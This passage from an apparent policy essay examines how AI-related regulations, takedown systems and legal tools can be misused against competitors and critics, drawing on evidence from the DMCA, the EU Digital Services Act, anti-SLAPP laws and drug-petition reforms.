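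In August the White House finished the detailed framework but did not publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. The government can review a model for 30 days before release, and the developer must limit its own employees' access during that time. Open-weight models are exempt. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it.

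The government has a good reason to keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, attackers would learn what it looks for and developers could train models to pass. But that doesn't explain why it also keeps secret the list of "trusted partners", who get early access to new models. A partner could be a competitor of the company whose model it receives, as Amazon was when Anthropic gave it Mythos. Early access lets a partner find dangerous flaws before the public is exposed to them, but it also lets a competitor study a rival's product and choose when to raise an alarm.

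The rules may affect small developers in less obvious ways. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller labs are discontented and that much of the industry doesn't know the thresholds. Most small firms' models probably fall below the thresholds and so avoid the 30-day delay. But hospitals might prefer reviewed models, much as they might prefer developers with published safety frameworks, and Larkfield couldn't volunteer for a review without being told the conditions.

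The Center for American Progress warned that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. The Center gave no evidence that this had happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect such favoritism because they haven't seen the standard used to make these decisions.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The Pentagon had already restricted Anthropic for different reasons. It wanted a contract allowing it to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to forbid using Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, after negotiations failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and designated the company a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to a US business before. The military could no longer use Claude,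 and neither could defense contractors on Pentagon work.

Two federal courts have ruled differently on the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 an appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Both rulings can stand because the government issued the designations under different laws, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the appeals court's ruling still stood as of mid-November.

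The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The worry is reasonable, since an army doesn't want a supplier to change or limit a tool during an operation. But every company that updates its models has this ability, including the competitors that could replace Anthropic. The argument therefore better explains why the Pentagon might want guarantees from all its AI suppliers than why it designated only one.

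OpenAI benefited, because it signed a contract to provide AI for classified systems shortly after Anthropic's negotiations broke down, but that doesn't show it had any part in the designation. The Pentagon had its own dispute with Anthropic and didn't need a competitor's complaint. The case is closer to a SLAPP than to the drug companies' petitions, because the California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for what it said.

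### Distillation and the terms that forbid it

Developers can also restrict competitors by contract. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, forbid distillation to build a competing model in their terms. Distillation itself is common and often legitimate, since companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), Reuters quoted a US official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with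 Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

Outsiders can't easily check such accusations, because most of the evidence is in the accuser's records. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. That averages roughly 670 per account, no more than for many ordinary business customers. Anthropic therefore had to rely on patterns across accounts, such as coordinated timing and similar questions. A safety researcher who runs thousands of test questions could produce some of the same patterns.

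Copyright gives developers little help against distillation. The US Copyright Office says that material generated entirely by AI isn't protected, so developers depend on contracts, which bind only the customers who accepted them. A company that gets the outputs from someone else's public dataset may not have accepted any contract.

For a customer, the bigger danger is that a supplier can enforce its terms without going to court. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's staff had broken its terms by using its coding tools. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard practice, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests and comparisons. OpenAI could fall back on its own models, but a startup whose only product runs on Claude would be offline while it argued with Anthropic over what counts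 as competing.

### Limits on Chinese and open-weight models

In January 2025 DeepSeek released a free open-weight model that rivaled OpenAI's best reasoning model. Two months later, in a submission to the White House, OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and compared it to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company whose equipment the United States restricts. It proposed requiring countries that want the fullest access to American AI chips to ban Chinese models that threaten privacy and security. After the press reported that OpenAI wanted DeepSeek banned, the company said it was only asking foreign data centers to avoid risky Chinese technology, not asking anyone to stop individuals from using such models.

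On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that US companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customize and work well. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026).

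The table sets the security argument for each restriction beside the companies that would gain from it.

| Restriction | Security case | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Export order on Fable and Mythos | Keeps a powerful hacking tool from foreign attackers | Developers of competing models gain Anthropic's customers |
| Supply-chain designation | The military shouldn't depend on a supplier that can limit its tools | Other AI companies gain defense contracts |
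| Crackdown on distillation | Stops foreign labs from copying dangerous abilities without the safeguards | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google face weaker competitors |
| Limits on Chinese models | China's government could pressure developers, and hidden flaws are hard to find | US developers lose a cheap competitor |
| Contract bans on building competitors | Lets a developer cut off suspicious accounts quickly | The developer decides who may compete with it |

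The scope of a rule is better evidence of its purpose than who profits from it. Some risks depend on how a customer uses a Chinese model. Someone who types medical records into DeepSeek's own app sends them to a Chinese company, while a hospital that runs the open weights on its own computers does not. A hidden flaw in the weights could affect both, and it would matter more in a power station than in a restaurant guide. A rule written for security would treat these uses differently, but a company trying to get rid of a cheaper rival would want them all banned. The House chairs' recommendation is fairly narrow by this measure. Their support for American open models would also create competitors for the large closed developers.

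Restrictions on open weights are also hard to enforce. Developers can't recall published copies, so export controls can work only at certain chokepoints, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the August framework for reviewing American models doesn't apply to released open models, and that the dispute over Chinese models is a separate negotiation about access and government purchasing.

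A ban on use would therefore mostly restrict companies that obey American law. Suppose Larkfield had built its speech model by adapting a Chinese one and wanted to sell it to a federal hospital. Under the House chairs' proposal, Larkfield would have to start again from another model or give up the contract, while Corvane, which trained its own model, would not have to change anything.

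## Evidence on which safeguards reduce abuse

Legislators have copied most of the safeguards in the AI laws from copyright, libel and drug regulation, so there is some evidence of how well they work. A safeguard can raise the cost of filing a claim, or make false claims less likely to succeed or more likely to be punished, but any of these can also deter people with good claims.

### Penalties for false claims

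Under section 512(f) of the DMCA, anyone who knowingly sends a false notice is liable for the victim's losses, including legal fees. Stephanie Lenz tested this rule after she posted a 29-second video in 2007 of her small children dancing to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". Universal Music managed Prince's copyrights, and an assistant in its legal department put her video on a list of more than 200 for YouTube to remove. His guidelines were to check whether the song was the focus of the video, and they did not mention fair use.

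In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (amended 2016), the Ninth Circuit ruled that a sender must consider fair use before sending a takedown notice. The sender's conclusion must be sincere but need not be reasonable. The court left it to a trial to decide whether Universal had sincerely reached any conclusion about fair use, but the two sides settled in 2018 before a trial took place.

A case from August 2026 shows how little the sender of a copyright takedown notice has to do to consider fair use. Channel 781, a volunteer journalism group in Waltham, Massachusetts, posted clips of city meetings that the local public-access station had filmed. The station sent notices against 15 videos, and YouTube disabled the group's whole account days before a local election, according to EFF's *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (2026). EFF represents the group and plans to appeal.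 The station's employee had read an email and watched a YouTube video about fair use, then decided that clips without commentary didn't qualify. The judge thought that was enough and considered it irrelevant whether the station had wanted to censor its critics, as the law professor Eric Goldman explains in *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*.

Victims rarely win under this standard. Goldman's *How Have Section 512(f) Cases Fared Since 2017* (2019) found at least 25 recent cases that mentioned section 512(f), none of which the victim had won on the merits. He could think of only two final rulings for victims in the law's first 21 years. There have been a few since, including a trial victory he described in *A 512(f) Plaintiff Wins at Trial!*, where he added that he knew of no perjury prosecution over a takedown notice in 23 years. Technology & Marketing Law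 Blog's *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases* (2024) reported several rulings that year in favor of victims, including one in a case against a man who had posed as an employee of the game company Bungie and sent 96 fake notices.

Most victims who win do so because the other side never appears in court. A record label won that way in January 2026 against a singer who had falsely claimed to own one of its songs. The label asked for about $120,000, and the magistrate judge recommended about $19,000, including $360.63 for lost streaming income, according to Goldman's *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices*. Goldman thinks the label will probably never collect the money.

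A penalty that courts almost never impose can't deter much. YouTube judged that more than 160,000 removal requests in 2025 were probably lies. If US courts punished ten of those senders, which is a high estimate, the chance of punishment would be about 1 in 16,000. The penalty would have to exceed $190 million to deter Corvane from sending its false launch-week notice. This estimate ignores private settlements, and fear of a lawsuit may still restrain some large companies.

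A stricter standard would make punishment more likely but would also catch honest people. If senders of takedown notices had to be reasonable as well as sincere, a photographer who misjudged fair use could owe the uploader's legal bills. Judge Milan Smith, who partly dissented in *Lenz*, suggested a narrower change, holding senders liable if they knew that they didn't know whether their claim was true. That rule would cover a contractor who reports files without opening them, but not a photographer who considered fair use and got it wrong.

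The Take It Down Act has no penalty for false requests, and SB 53 has none for false reports from the public. The EU AI Act lets authorities fine companies that give misleading answers to a regulator's request, but that power wouldn't cover an unprompted complaint from Corvane. The NO FAKES bill would set a minimum of $25,000 per false notice, which would help victims whose losses are as small as the record label's.

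### Counter-notices

GitHub processed more than 2,000 takedown notices in 2024, and only 41 were contested or retracted, according to TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year*. As a result, 103 projects stayed online, equal to 0.3% of the number taken down.

YouTube forwarded only 21% of the counter-notices it received in the second half of 2023 to the person who had complained, according to the *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*. It rejected most of the others because they lacked a required detail, such as an address, or didn't explain why the uploader had the right to use the material. Lenz's first counter-notice failed for a similar reason, because it didn't properly acknowledge the penalty for perjury. She found a lawyer who would work for free, and her second counter-notice succeeded.

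Fiala and Husovec, whose experiment I describe below, list four possible reasons why people don't object:

- The material isn't worth the trouble.
- They assume that the host and the complainant know the law better.
- They expect the host to ignore them.
- They fear retaliation from the host.

YouTube creators commonly fear losing their channels, which EFF says can happen if they dispute a claim and lose. Sending a counter-notice can also lead to a lawsuit. In March 2026, a judge allowed a section 512(f) claim to proceed against a lawyer who had sent counter-notices for an anonymous client, allegedly without watching the videos. Goldman suspects that the judge was stricter with this lawyer than courts usually are with companies that send automated takedown notices without checking them.

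Surveys suggest that people object more when it is safer to do so. Only 34% of the people in Penney's survey said they would challenge a takedown they thought was wrong, and women and people with strong privacy concerns were less willing than others. In a 2020 French government survey, summarized by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 58% of people whose uploads a platform had blocked said they had challenged the most recent block, and 56% of those challenges succeeded. The surveys aren't directly comparable, since one asked what people would do and the other what they had done. But the gap may partly reflect that contesting a block on a platform usually takes a few clicks, while a DMCA counter-notice requires an oath and a home address.

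Hosts could also check claims themselves, as GitHub does when someone says that a project breaks a technical lock. GitHub received 645 such claims in 2025, 41% more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. It also has a $1 million fund to help developers defend themselves. This kind of review suits a company that gets a few hundred claims a year and depends on developers' goodwill, but it is expensive for one that handles millions.

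In its 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony*, the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold a service provider liable for its users' copyright infringement. This makes hosts less likely to lose money by leaving material up. GitHub says the decision gives platforms more room to side with developers. Nobody appears to have measured whether hosts now remove lawful material less often.

A written exemption for parody doesn't seem to prevent many removals by itself. Erickson and Kretschmer followed 1,839 music-video parodies uploaded to YouTube in 2012 and found that copyright notices had removed 32.9% of them within four years. Removals depended on what rights-holders wanted, not on changes in whether the law allowed parody. The exemptions in the NO FAKES bill may therefore do little, especially since its counter-notice would be harder to file than the one in copyright law.

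### Appeals to a neutral body

Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, tested whether an outside body that hears appeals would make hosts more careful. They had 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands play a game in pairs, as "hosts" and "creators", without telling them it was about takedowns.

In each round, a host had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. "Yes" meant removing the creator's material and "no" meant keeping it up. The right answer was "yes" half the time. The host and the creator each started with 10 tokens, and a removal cost the creator 4. Each time a host wrongly kept material up, the host's risk of losing all earnings from that set of five rounds rose by 10 percentage points. Wrongful removals cost the host nothing, as in real life.

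A creator could pay 2 tokens to object, but the objection had only a 25% chance of reaching the host. Half the groups could also appeal to an outside body for another 5 tokens. The body always ruled correctly, and the host had to obey it. A creator who won got 8 tokens and recovered the 4 lost to the removal, while the host paid the costs. Appealing was worthwhile only for creators who were at least about 58% sure of being right, since they spent 7 tokens for a chance to gain 12.

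| Last 15 rounds | No outside body | Outside body |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts' first decisions that were wrong | 42% | 37% |
| Wrongful removals, as a share of first decisions | 30% | 19% |
| Material wrongly kept up, as a share of first decisions | 12% | 18% |
| Removals that creators contested | 12% | 44% |
| Final outcomes that were correct | 58% | 75% |
| Average earnings per round, host | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
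| Average earnings per round, creator | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

Creators without an outside body learned that objecting was pointless, and objected less often as the game went on. Creators who had one appealed in 90 of the 97 cases in which they could, and won 58 times. Most of the improvement came from these appeals, because hosts' first decisions improved significantly only on the easier mazes, so the body would probably have achieved little if creators had not used it.

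With the outside body, hosts also kept more material that should have come down. These errors rose from 12% to 18% of decisions, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. Creators almost never appealed decisions in their favor, so most of these mistakes stood. By my rough subtraction, wrongful removals fell to about 7% of final outcomes, and most of the remaining errors were material wrongly kept up. If the material were fake nudes, those errors would harm the victims. No player in the game represented them, and Fiala and Husovec acknowledge that their analysis leaves out complainants.

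The European Union has since tried a version of this idea. Under Article 21 of its Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms, users can take disputes to independent bodies that national regulators have certified. The proposed law Fiala and Husovec discussed would have made the decisions binding, but the final law only requires platforms to engage in good faith.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and made about 10,300 decisions, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72% of those decisions, it ruled for the user by default because the platform hadn't sent the material. When it could review the material, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. It overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed and 63% of the decisions to leave up something a user had reported. The process therefore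 helps people who make honest reports as well as people whose posts are removed.

These percentages don't show how often platforms are wrong overall, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. The bodies may also have a reason to side with users, because users choose which body to go to and platforms pay. Agence Europe reporter Isalia Stieffatre gives a similar figure from the European Commission, which said the bodies overturned 52% of the platform decisions they examined in the first half of 2025.

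Platforms often ignore the rulings. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports results from User Rights, a German body where Eder and Russo work. TikTok ended up handling the material as User Rights had recommended in about 90% of the cases against it, compared with about 13% for Meta. In the laboratory experiment, the host had to obey the rulings, so much of the benefit may depend on a requirement that the final law left out.

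The process is also too slow to protect a product launch or an election post. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average. It doesn't accept disputes about copyright or impersonation, so it might reject many disputes about digital replicas. None of the US laws and bills on AI content creates such a body.

### Vetting complainants and suspending abusers

Regulators can limit who gets to complain or give some complaints priority. Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets national regulators name "trusted flaggers", organizations with proven expertise whose notices platforms must handle first. These organizations must publish yearly reports, and a regulator can revoke their status if they send too many inaccurate notices. Under Article 23, platforms must warn people who often send clearly unfounded notices, then stop processing their notices for a time.

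YouTube's figures for late 2023 are the best available comparison between open and restricted tools.

| Removal tool | Requests judged probably abusive | Requests invalid for other reasons | Removals that uploaders contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | 6.17% | 6.48% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool (restricted) | 0.96% | 4.04% | 1.8% |
| Enterprise Webform (restricted) | 0.00% | 1.34% | 1.5% |

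The difference is large, but YouTube didn't assign people to tools at random. A film studio is less likely than an anonymous stranger to lie about owning a film, whichever tool it uses. Vetting also doesn't prevent careless claims. A news channel with access to YouTube's automated matching system once uploaded public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover as its own. The system then made claims against everyone else who had used the footage, including NASA.

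A small number of people can send a large share of bad complaints, so suspending them could help a lot. By my calculation, ignoring requests from "Ella Miller" would have removed about three-quarters of the doubtful requests in the Google image-search sample. Suspension works less well against people like the T-shirt sellers Google sued, who allegedly used at least 65 accounts. YouTube closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for trying to abuse its copyright tools, yet more than 6% of requests on its public form were still abusive in 2025.

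Suspensions do little harm to honest complainants if platforms count only clearly unfounded notices, as the DSA requires. Vetting harms them more, because a teenager with one fake nude to report can't become a trusted flagger and has to wait behind those who are. The EU AI Act restricts access to only two of its reporting channels, its scientists' alerts and its whistleblower tool. The Take It Down Act has no vetting for complainants and doesn't require platforms to suspend those who lie.

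### Early dismissal of lawsuits

California's 1992 anti-SLAPP law has served as a model for many other states. The defendant files a motion, usually within 60 days of receiving the lawsuit, and evidence gathering normally pauses. The defendant must show that the suit concerns protected speech or petitioning. The plaintiff must then produce enough evidence to show a reasonable chance of winning. If the plaintiff can't, the judge dismisses the claim and the plaintiff pays the defendant's legal fees.

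Anti-SLAPP laws help some defendants. A judge dismissed X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate after about eight months, partly under California's anti-SLAPP law, though X's appeal has gone on for much longer. But the 49% dismissal rate that First Amendment Watch found doesn't show how many suits these laws prevented, because unfiled suits leave no court decisions. A better study would compare the change in the number of suits against critics after a state passed such a law with the change in similar states that didn't.

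This protection can hurt plaintiffs with real grievances, because they have to prove their case before they can demand the defendant's documents. MeetingTV might struggle to do that in its suit against Koi Security, since Koi holds most of the records of how the mistake happened. Powerful defendants can also use anti-SLAPP laws. In 2018 a judge dismissed Stormy Daniels's defamation suit against President Trump under Texas's law and ordered her to pay about $293,000 of his legal fees.

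State anti-SLAPP laws generally don't apply to claims under federal law, so they would do little for a satirist sued under the NO FAKES Act. They also rarely help an outsider subpoenaed in someone else's lawsuit, as Encode was by OpenAI.

The EU's 2024 directive against lawsuits meant to silence public criticism gave member states until May 7, 2026, to put its rules into national law. A court can dismiss a "manifestly unfounded" claim early, and the plaintiff has to show that the claim isn't unfounded. It can also make the plaintiff deposit money for the defendant's costs. The directive is too recent for anyone to have measured its effects, and it covers only cross-border cases.

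### Rules for petitions to regulators

Congress changed the rules for petitions about generic drugs in 2007 to remove the reward for delay. The FDA may no longer delay a generic because of a petition unless it decides the delay is necessary to protect public health. Companies must certify when they learned of the problem and who is paying them to raise it. The same reform gave the agency its deadline for answering petitions and its power to reject them immediately.

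The reform doesn't seem to have discouraged companies from filing, since Feldman and colleagues found that petitions increased. A decade after the reform, the FDA had still never used its power to reject a petition immediately. In 2019 the agency published a list of signs that a petition is meant to cause delay, such as filing just before a generic could win approval, and said it would refer suspicious cases to the FTC.

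The FDA has reported few delayed approvals, so petitions may still do less damage than before, but no one has a reliable count from before 2007 for comparison.

The certification is the easiest part to copy for AI. It takes an honest complainant a few minutes and makes it riskier to hold back a known problem until a rival's launch week. Neither SB 53 nor Article 89 of the EU AI Act requires complainants to say when they found the problem or who paid them to look for it. The certification would matter most if California adopts the proposed emergency shutdown power, because a report could then lead to a model being taken offline. Officials would also need a way to test the claim quickly, and Anthropic's draft severity scale is one starting point.

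### Protection for good-faith testing

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies protect people who test their models in good faith and follow their rules for reporting flaws. Companies would promise not to sue these people for the testing (a legal safe harbor) or suspend their accounts over it (a technical safe harbor). To keep out people who merely claim to be researchers, Longpre and colleagues suggested letting independent parties such as universities help decide who qualifies, or giving suspended researchers a fair appeal.

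That October, the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI researchers from the DMCA's ban on breaking technical locks, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. The exemption would have covered people testing models for problems such as bias. The office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over accounts and access, which an exemption wouldn't change.

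The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits companies to give outside evaluators access to their riskiest models. Companies also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing the models or publishing their findings. The evaluators must avoid disrupting the service, misusing private data or using their findings to threaten the company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, and the promise seems to cover only evaluators the company has let in, so it may not protect uninvited critics.

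In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for finding security flaws, published a standard promise that companies can adopt to protect good-faith AI testing. It binds only the companies that adopt it.

Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these promises leads to more safety research on AI. The closest evidence comes from ordinary software. The Pentagon opened a channel in 2016 for outsiders to report flaws in its websites without fear of legal action, and had received 50,000 reports by March 2024. Many of the people who reported flaws would probably not have done so without the promise, but publicity and the prestige of hacking the Pentagon must have attracted some of them.

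A safe harbor can also be misused. Corvane could label its staff as researchers and use their protected accounts to collect outputs from Larkfield's model for distillation. A company that offers a safe harbor could reduce this risk by limiting how much a researcher may collect without permission, and by letting someone outside the company decide whether to allow more.

### Public archives of complaints

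Researchers know about many abuses in the copyright system only because Google and others gave the Lumen archive copies of the takedown notices they received. The archive made it possible to link the backdated copies that reputation firms used against news articles. It also shows how abuse varies between countries and periods. Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren examined requests against 9,890 Israeli web addresses and found that 66% were really about reputation, most of them from a single sender. Of the requests that concerned copyright, at least 88% targeted clear infringement. In Urban and Quilter's 2006 study, 55% of the notices involved competitors.

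Another study used Lumen to see how people react to a takedown. It followed nearly 10,000 Twitter accounts and found that they posted 3.2% less after receiving a notice. Some of the missing posts would probably have been pirated material, and the study didn't examine what people had stopped posting.

An archive of takedown notices helps prevent abuse only if someone searches it and someone acts on the findings, as Google did when it restored links after the *Wall Street Journal*'s investigation. Contributing to Lumen is voluntary, and Twitter stopped in 2023. GitHub publishes the notices it receives, which let developers see what Anthropic had asked for in the Claude Code takedown.

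Public archives of complaints can expose honest complainants. A complaint about a fake nude, for example, could reveal the victim's name and where to find the picture. Platforms could remove such details and give the full records only to approved researchers. The DSA already requires platforms to send the Commission a short explanation of nearly every moderation decision, but not the complaint that prompted it. The Take It Down Act requires no archive, and California will publish only yearly totals of incident reports.

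### Safeguards in the AI laws and bills

"Untested" in this table means that there is no published test of whether the safeguard reduces abuse or encourages research.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Take It Down Act | NO FAKES bill | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for false claims | Victims rarely win under section 512(f) | None | At least $25,000 per notice | None for the public | None for unprompted complaints |
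| Exemption for news or satire | Little effect on music parodies | Criminal section only | Yes, unless sexually explicit | Not relevant | Lighter labeling duty for satire |
| Counter-notice | People rarely use it | None | Notarized, and the host may decline | Not relevant | Accused company can see the file |
| Neutral appeal outside court | Helped in the laboratory; mixed results in the EU | None | None | None | None, though the DSA covers social media |
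| Vetted complainants | Less abuse on YouTube's restricted tools | None | None | None | Scientific panel and whistleblower tool |
| Suspension of repeat abusers | **Untested** | None | None | None | None, though the DSA covers platforms |
| Early dismissal and costs | Courts dismiss about half of suits; deterrence **untested** | No private lawsuits | State laws mostly don't apply | Not relevant | Separate 2024 directive |
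| Certification of timing and funding | **Untested** separately; drug petitions kept rising | None | None | None | None |
| Protection for testers | **Untested** for AI | Criminal section exempts scientific purposes | Universities, libraries and archives | Employees who report dangers | Voluntary code of practice |
| Public archive | Exposed abuse; deterrence **untested** | None | None | Anonymous yearly totals | None |
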